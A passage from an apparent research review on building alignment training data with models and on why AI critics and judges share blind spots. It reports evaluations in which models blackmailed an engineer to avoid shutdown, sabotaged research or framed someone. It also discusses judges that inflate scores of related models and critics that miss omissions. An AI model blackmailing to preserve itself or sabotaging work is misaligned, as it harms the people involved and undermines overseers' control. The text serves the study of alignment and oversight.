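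For each principle, the model then came up with types of prompt, a scenario for each type and a message from the user. In its first, unrealistic messages, the imaginary users introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and organised everything neatly. The researchers told the model to correct these habits. A less visible limit is that every user in this dataset has a dilemma. The dataset leaves out people who may not realise that there is anything ethical to discuss, such as someone who asks only about the cost of care homes.

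Next, the model answered each message with a relevant part of the constitution in its instructions, and a fresh copy of the model rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Focusing on one part makes the answer less likely to include considerations from other parts of the constitution or from outside it.

Rewriting the answers was the most important step. Without it, a model trained on the dataset misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for the full process. Skipping the revision of the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. A blind spot in the model that rewrites the answers could therefore have a large effect on the student.

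Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude write longer documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories. Claude listed about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude then revised each document. It was told not to penalise a document for being incomplete, because each was meant to cover only a small part of the constitution. That instruction is reasonable for a single document, but a reviewer that reads one document at a time cannot tell whether something is missing from the whole collection.

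### Training close to the test and far from it

The researchers developed this process after finding a gap in Anthropic's earlier safety training. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did models from other companies. The models acted on their own and used tools such as email, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of user chats without tools.

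Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on ideas about AI from its pretraining data, including science fiction, in situations its safety training doesn't cover. Two results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

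The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training on situations close to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and a judge model removed the responses in which the AI chose the unethical option. In a second version, the researchers added instructions that led Claude to reason about its ethics while answering, then removed those instructions before training. The table shows the effects on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

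| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The model trained on the conversations also did better on an older, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on either amount of test-like data. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which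 was not trained on those scenarios.

A developer who relied on the blackmail test could therefore close the gap on that test but leave much of it open elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The results were worse when the researchers selected responses with Anthropic's reward model instead of the judge model. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in these scenarios.

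### Covering situations and covering reasons

A simple calculation shows why reasons might transfer better. Suppose ten considerations matter in ethical questions, and each either applies or doesn't in a given situation. There are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of situation. Teaching the right action case by case requires examples of all 1,024, while a dataset that teaches the considerations needs to cover only ten, provided the model learns to combine them.

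Teaching reasons fills many gaps between situations, but a missing reason can also cause errors in more of them. The model may go wrong in 1 case out of 1,024 if the first dataset lacks a kind of situation, but in all 512 kinds of situation where a consideration applies if the second dataset lacks that consideration.

The drop in misbehaviour from 15% to about 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because both datasets used the same kind of situation and showed the AI behaving well. Results were similar when the datasets had the same number of conversations. The advice data also support this conclusion, but they differ from the test-like data in several ways, including the extra rewriting step. Without that step, training on the advice data led to slightly more misbehaviour than training on the scenarios that showed only good actions (19% against 15%), so the advice format alone does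 not explain the result.

Advice conversations may also teach a model to bring up things the user hasn't mentioned. In one example the researchers picked at random, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to cut off without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests making human approval faster. The care-home adviser lacked this kind of habit. But the tests measured whether the trained models took harmful actions, so they don't show whether the habit carried over to other subjects.

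Varied training situations still help. In another experiment, the researchers took chats with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model did not need, and varied the instructions before each chat, but kept the users' requests the same. Reinforcement learning in these settings led to a small but significant improvement on the tests of blackmail and similar behaviour.

### Adding values before post-training

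Developers can also teach values earlier, through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on a large set of stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution. But the model described its beliefs differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so it had not fully adopted the values it could describe.

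Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such documents work when included from the start of training. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus model-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered situations from only some of the questions.

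| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped just as much on questions they didn't cover. Much of the effect also remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training made the model with good examples slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which covered deception and the pursuit of power by AI systems, and the public safety data they used for post-training, which mainly covered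 misuse by people.

The test was simple, though, and every question listed the aligned action as an option, so a model could choose it without being able to think of it on its own.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted AI-written reflections into existing documents instead of adding new ones. A Qwen model read part of a document and, guided by a constitution, wrote a first-person reflection on it. The researchers added these reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, to about 10% of the documents and pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters.

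Every document that a classifier rated as harmful got a reflection, as did a random sample of about 6% of the remaining text. Each group made up about half of the text with reflections. An ordinary page about care homes would therefore usually have had no reflection, even if it raised an ethical question. The Qwen model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers for post-training, so a consideration it tended to overlook could be missing from both stages. Taking the post-training data from another source is not an easy fix, because the benefits shrank when that data did not match the reflections.

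Models that had the reflections from the start followed the constitution better and made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining did not improve those choices. Starting early gave an advantage over starting late of 19 points in the larger models and about 4 points in the smaller ones. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), adding the reflections late worked at least as well as adding them early.

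Tice and colleagues found a much smaller advantage from starting early. After post-training, models that saw good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its training. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs facing choices much like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections were comments on many kinds of web pages. It may be that models can learn from a few documents close to the test even late in training but need longer to learn broader values, though neither study tested this explanation.

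### One model as writer, editor and judge

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used Claude Opus 5 for nearly every step of making their data. The model extracted principles from sections of Claude's constitution, invented scenarios that put pressure on them, wrote conversations and stories, revised the prompts, and scored the results for quality and consistency with the constitution. If it overlooks a consideration when it writes a scenario, it may well overlook the same one when it scores the answer. The researchers checked random samples by hand, but this is unlikely to reveal an omission that all the documents share.

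They also made a control dataset with almost the same process, replacing the constitution with a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. Each dataset had about 18,000 documents. They trained a small LoRA addition on each and subtracted one from the other:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

As before, $W_0$ stands for the original parameters. $B_C A_C$ is the addition learned from the constitution data, $B_K A_K$ is the addition learned from the control data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The subtraction removes effects that the two datasets share, such as effects on tone and format. In principle, it could also cancel a shared bad habit, such as never saying "I don't know". But it cannot supply a consideration that is missing from both datasets, because neither addition contains anything about it.

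The training data included no harmful requests, but it made the models better at resisting them. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate of successful defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns was about 30 percentage points higher with one addition than with the other, but the rate of refusing harmless requests was also 10 to 18 percentage points higher. Claude models did much of the grading, so their blind spots could affect the results as well as the training data.

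The control data, by contrast, made the model easier to jailbreak. They contained many examples of careful, helpful work and nothing that encouraged harmful behaviour, but no discussion of values. Training on text that leaves out values can therefore weaken a model's existing safety behaviour.

### Adding concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, thought ordinary alignment data neglected compassion towards animals, so they added it. They used a Gemini model to generate roughly 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with such compassion, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, the model trained on the documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

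The comparison favours the documents, because the model trained on them had 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other model had 0.19 million. Another limitation is that the same version of Gemini wrote the documents and graded the answers. Still, the study suggests that a fairly small dataset can make a model take a neglected consideration into account.

The new data also had a gap. The documents consistently described concern for animals as good for efficiency, innovation and other practical goals. But protecting animals is sometimes expensive or inconvenient, and the student had few or no examples where it was worth doing anyway. A model could learn from these documents to mention animal welfare only when it is also profitable.

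The advantage also disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 unrelated examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it was a less demanding test of whether a value survives training on other things. Anthropic also saw improvements in its released models, however.

### Whether a model needs to see bad conduct

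If developers remove all bad behaviour from alignment data, a student model may learn what a good AI does without learning what to avoid or why. Tice and colleagues raise this concern about their filtered model, which had seen little or nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations and so probably didn't know what to consider in them. Their examples of good behaviour often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

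Their results support only part of the objection. Removing discussion of AI led to fewer misaligned choices than training on ordinary web text, so ignorance did not make the model worse. Adding good examples worked much better, and about equally well whether or not the researchers also removed the web's discussion of AI. The benefit seems to have come from seeing an AI face a temptation and reject it, which model-written documents can supply. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with added bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later.

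Lowet and Kurzeja's method succeeded with data that contained no attacks, but this doesn't settle the objection. They applied it to models that had already been through their developers' post-training, which had probably included harmful requests. Their result doesn't show how a model would respond to harmful requests if it had never encountered any in training.

In its document pipeline, Anthropic tells the writing model to avoid any example of a Claude model acting against the constitution, because the student model might learn that it behaves this way. This precaution is sensible but could exclude useful examples, such as an AI that makes a mistake, admits it and repairs the damage. Developers can also show a model being tempted without showing it misbehave. For instance, Kutasov and colleagues found that training was more effective when an instruction to stop at nothing came before well-behaved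 responses.

### Evidence on inherited omissions

There is very little direct evidence that models inherit moral or safety omissions from the models that write their training data. None of these studies compared teacher models that differed only in what they failed to mention. They changed the training data and measured the student model's choices, often on tests that already stated the danger. The animal study came closer to measuring whether a model takes a consideration into account, but it added that consideration deliberately and did not test whether its absence passes from one model to another.

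The blackmail case is good evidence that a gap in alignment data can cause bad behaviour. But the gap did not come from a teacher model, because people had decided to use mostly chats in Claude 4's safety training. Lowet and Kurzeja also deliberately left values out of their control data.

Other experiments show that harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in data that look harmless. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, for example, Dixit (2026) removed every harmful action from a set of agent records, but students still leaked confidential information about as often (24.6% of the time, compared with 24.9%). Like the earlier experiments on trait transfer, this one did not test whether omissions spread the same way.

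A direct test would need two teacher models with the same knowledge and skills, one of which rarely raises a particular consideration unless asked. Researchers would have both answer the same questions, then train two identical student models, one on each teacher's answers. They would then ask the students open questions on new subjects and count how often each raised the consideration unprompted. People would have to decide in advance what a complete answer includes, because a judge model with the same blind spot could give both students full marks.

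## Why AI critics miss the same gaps

A recipe may leave out the warning that undercooked kidney beans are dangerous, and an AI critic can miss the omission for two reasons. The critic may have the same gap in its knowledge as the model that wrote the recipe, or it may have the knowledge and still not detect that the warning is missing.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and each get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions, and the second model will correctly answer about 90 of the questions the first got wrong. If they are both wrong on 55 questions, the second will correctly answer only 45 of the questions the first got wrong. Both models are 90% accurate in either case, so their accuracy doesn't show how well one can check the other.

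How often the models agree doesn't show it either, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Error consistency, a measure with the same form as Fleiss's kappa, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. With 55 shared mistakes, both models are right on 855 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.91 and $k$ is 0.5. With 10 shared mistakes, $k$ is 0.

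Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. They applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

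Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend more directly by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might fool people too. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

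A developer who wants an independent critic may not be able to tell which models are related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

### What shared mistakes do to a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for the others. A wrong answer then counts as right if the judge gave the same one. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions the judge had missed. A filter based on such a judge would therefore discard facts that the writing model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

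Goel and colleagues had language models judge free-text answers without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study gave models that made mistakes similar to their own higher scores than the models' accuracy explained. The evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

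### More accurate critics and more independent ones

A critic can improve by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, that share is

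$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from related mistakes. Suppose a model accepts 20% of false claims, its critic accepts 10%, and the correlation is 0.3. Then 5.6% of false claims get past both, 2% by chance and 3.6% because their mistakes are related. A more independent critic, with a correlation of 0.2, would lower the total to 4.4%. Halving the critic's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.3 would lower the total to 3.6%.

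The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). Activations might contain doubts that the model doesn't express. When the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted claims equally often, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims by their answers and 9.1% by their probes.

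Nearly all of this improvement came from accuracy. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, but the term for related mistakes fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for answers, 0.28 for probes, and higher still for a second type of probe. The probes also had an advantage over the models' answers because they were trained on labelled examples.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

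Gorbett and colleagues can also prove that some shared mistakes exist without knowing the right answers. They ask each model whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models do so, they share a mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove 2% to 11%. It misses any mistake that the two models make consistently. It also needs a claim to test, and an answer about care homes that never mentions the father's wishes makes no claim about them that a critic could contradict.

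### Different designs, same errors

One could also look for independence in decision models, a different kind of judge that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, with no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two of these, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

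The researchers examined the 84 errors about which Jev had been most confident. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error. If each model had given that verdict as often as it did in comparable cases, about 50% would have repeated it. For Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Combining the judges therefore added little. A system that kept the decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of these language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Taking the median verdict of several judges was no better.

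"Error" here means a departure from the human ratings, which are not always a reliable standard. Where several people had rated the same texts, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were in cases where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In that case, all the judges went wrong because they lacked the same instruction, and using a different model would not fix that.

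Shared training data could also contribute to AI critics missing the same gaps. Decider's training code uses verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol's sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the judges in the comparison. Perplexity doesn't publish how much of Decider's training data came from Sol. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

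### Preference leakage

A student may also get a good score because it learned from its judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use that term for cases where a judge inflates a student's score because the judge, or a close relative of it, wrote the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For two judges $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

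$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the share of wins that judge $j$ gives to judge $i$'s student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student only 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero.

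With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last figure doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini to test how closely related the judge and the model that produced the data have to be. The score stayed around 20% when the data came from a model trained on the judge's outputs. It fell to 8.9% when a related model from the same series did the judging, and to 2.8% with a more distant relative. The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student trained on the teacher's own answers, and 5.2% when it trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of other answers. A critic that only ranks answers therefore seems to pass on less of its preferences than a teacher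 that writes the answers.

Much of this taste is for style. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also found less leakage in judgements of objective qualities such as completeness than of subjective ones such as fairness. Their results are stronger evidence that judges reward a familiar style than that they overlook what their students leave out. A student could still learn its teacher's standard for a complete answer, and the teacher would then find nothing missing, but this experiment didn't test that.

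### Finding lines that somebody removed

A critic with all the relevant knowledge still has to notice a gap. *AbsenceBench*, a test by Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), makes this easy by giving the model both a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asking it to list the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. A standard file-comparison program could do this almost instantly.

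The researchers scored 14 models with F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its listed lines that are actually missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on code changes. Letting a model reason before it answered raised its score by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

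The three models tested were much better at finding added text than missing text. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code when the task was to find inserted lines from Harry Potter. Their scores for finding removed lines were on average 56.9% lower. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for AI critics because a mostly good answer may leave out only one thing.

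Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. At each step, the model compares what it is working on with a "key" for every earlier token and uses the tokens that match best. A removed line has no tokens in the copy, so there is no key to match. When the researchers put a marker wherever lines were missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are. A critic of ordinary text couldn't add a marker without already knowing about the gap.

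### Missing facts in clinical notes

Most critics don't have a complete original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case. Some doctors use AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note. A second model then reads the transcript and the note to look for problems. In three human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the scribes' errors.

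The study has a commercial connection. Its lead author's address is at the company Composo, and the team was already using one of the judges it tested in its production evaluation. The paper reports that this judge did poorly.

The researchers created the gaps themselves so they would know for certain what was missing. They could not treat clinicians' notes as complete, because all 98 they checked differed from their transcripts in ways that mattered. Instead, they had models extract the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and then made one change at a time. This produced 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed one. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks the main statement of a fact, such as an allergy. In the other 202, it has something added or altered.

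The researchers built eight judges from one GPT-family model by combining three two-way choices. Some judges checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked some judges once and others eight times, combining the eight answers. They then measured how often each judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing at random would give 0.5. The judges' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

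In practice, a judge gets one note, with no clean version to compare it with. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that also checked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but they flagged 32% of clean ones too.

None of the usual remedies produced a usable judge. The team's production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it didn't help, leaving detection at 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with or without the new instruction. Asking eight times instead of once helped only slightly. The researchers also used GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but its improvements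 disappeared on notes it hadn't used.

Unlike AI critics, human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other planted errors, though only about a quarter to a third of each. The comparison with AI critics is only indicative, because the texts and task were different and Fox and colleagues tested no people.

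### Listing the facts and then checking each one

Checking the note against a list of facts worked better than asking the model whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which a model first lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without access to the note. A second step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The model then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

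GEPA had independently produced nearly the same procedure. Its best early prompt told the judge to list the facts and then check them, but the tests allowed no reasoning and only a short answer, so the judge couldn't follow the instruction. With a larger reasoning budget, the same prompt worked in a single call. The table compares these two methods with ordinary judges.

| Method | Flawed note scored lower: added or altered content | Flawed note scored lower: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
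|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Team's production judge | 0.89 | 0.52 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| List-then-check pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List-then-check in one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, versus 45 cents for the pipeline. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a lower score.

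The list accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the same notes, a version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into one score loses much of the information, because one missing fact out of 38 changes the average by less than three percentage points. In one comparison, at the same rate of false alarms, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

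The pipeline may only be good at this particular test, because the researchers made the test by listing facts from transcripts and the pipeline finds omissions the same way. However, they report that a simpler list-based method, with different prompts and facts from a different model, did about as well at telling flawed notes from clean ones. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the doctor was one of the authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

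The method still misses most omissions, including almost all of some kinds. In 57 of the flawed notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the single prompt flagged four. The pipeline is also poor at spotting added or altered content, so it needs an ordinary judge alongside it.

Notes with omissions were harder to tell from complete ones when the notes were real rather than constructed. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier check had found no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second.

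The choice of model also matters. Among judges working without a list, a Gemini judge caught about 20% of omissions at a low false-alarm rate, which no GPT judge managed. The Gemini judge was still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

### How complete AI reviews of scientific papers are

Scientific peer review is a good place to study completeness, because several people usually review the same paper and researchers can compare their comments with a model's. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

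The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. All three AI reviewers did better on this measure than the lowest-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. But the models made more factual mistakes than the best human reviewers, with 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct compared with 92.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

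A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, roughly the same share as another human reviewer (26%). A panel of three models raised only 46%. The panel commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the points, so the models often criticized the same part for a different reason. Part of the shortfall is due to the set-up, which limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine.

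The models also made many of the same criticisms as one another. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another and found that 21% of pairs from two models made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two people. The limit on length exaggerates this difference, because shorter reviews produce a higher percentage for the same level of agreement. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 pairs match (25%), but if they make the same nine points, 9 of the 81 pairs match (11%). After a rough adjustment for the average length of the reviews, each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another model's review, still three times the roughly 0.3 matches each human criticism had in another person's. Another model (GPT-5.4) judged which criticisms matched, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

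Human reviews are not a complete standard either. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke et al., 2026) sorted reviewers' comments on 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 categories, such as writing, experiments and comparisons with earlier work. A single reviewer covered 5.1 categories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. Not every category matters for every paper, so the right number is probably below 23. Still, a model that learns from single human reviews sees examples that cover, on average, less than a quarter of the categories. And a test that counts only matches with human comments marks a model down for valid points the reviewers missed.

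### What critiques add to training data

A critique is most useful when the critic has something the writer lacked, such as a source document, as with the clinical notes, or different knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained large models on answers from smaller models that had specialised in a task. These large models got 42% of the test questions right that the small model had answered correctly but the large model still got wrong after training on correct answers. They had therefore learned things from a weaker teacher that they would otherwise have missed. They also gained more from teachers whose mistakes were less like their own.

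Suppose a developer has 1,000 model-written summaries, 300 of which leave out something important. If the single-prompt method works as well on them as on the constructed notes, it would flag about 111 of the 300, along with 43 of the 700 good summaries. If the developer repaired every flagged summary, a student model trained on the set would get more examples of complete summaries than before, but 189 of the 1,000 would still leave out something important.

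Running the same critic again would probably not find many more omissions. In one test, three runs of the pipeline each caught between 20.6% and 22.9% of the omissions, and 21.4% were caught by at least two runs. If the runs had been independent, only about 12% would have been caught by at least two, so the runs mostly caught the same omissions. The pipeline and the single prompt overlapped less, and using both would find somewhat more than either alone.

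A stricter critic also raises false alarms. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag any missing fact of at least medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because a good note leaves out many minor details. If a developer added all those details, a student model would learn to write longer texts that cover more but are harder to use.

List-then-check also needs a source for the list. The clinical pipeline could take its facts from a transcript. When the researchers tested its extraction step on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. A request for advice about a care home has no transcript to supply the right considerations. A model that critiques answers to such requests to make alignment data would have to list the considerations from what it has learned, and if it doesn't think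 of the father's wishes, an answer that ignores them will pass every check.

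## How to audit a dataset for what is missing

Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes found more omissions than ordinary judges did because it checked each note against a list of facts. A coverage audit does the same kind of check on a whole dataset, and then on the model trained on it.

The auditor first chooses a reference set, such as the subjects people ask a chatbot about. People or a model then assign each item in the data to an entry in that set, or to "other" if nothing fits. The auditor counts the items under each entry and compares the counts with the expected numbers. Finally, the auditor tests the trained model on the entries that are empty or nearly empty.

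Expected numbers matter because chance alone leaves some entries empty. If the items are independent, an entry with three expected items has a 5% chance of getting none, so about ten of 200 such entries would be empty even if the generator had no systematic gap. With ten expected items, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The cause of a gap affects how to repair it, because a larger dataset will probably fill a chance gap but may never fill a systematic one.

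If many items end up in the "other" entry, the list is incomplete. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) sorted prompts by a standard list of AI risks and added a category for harmful prompts that fitted nowhere else.

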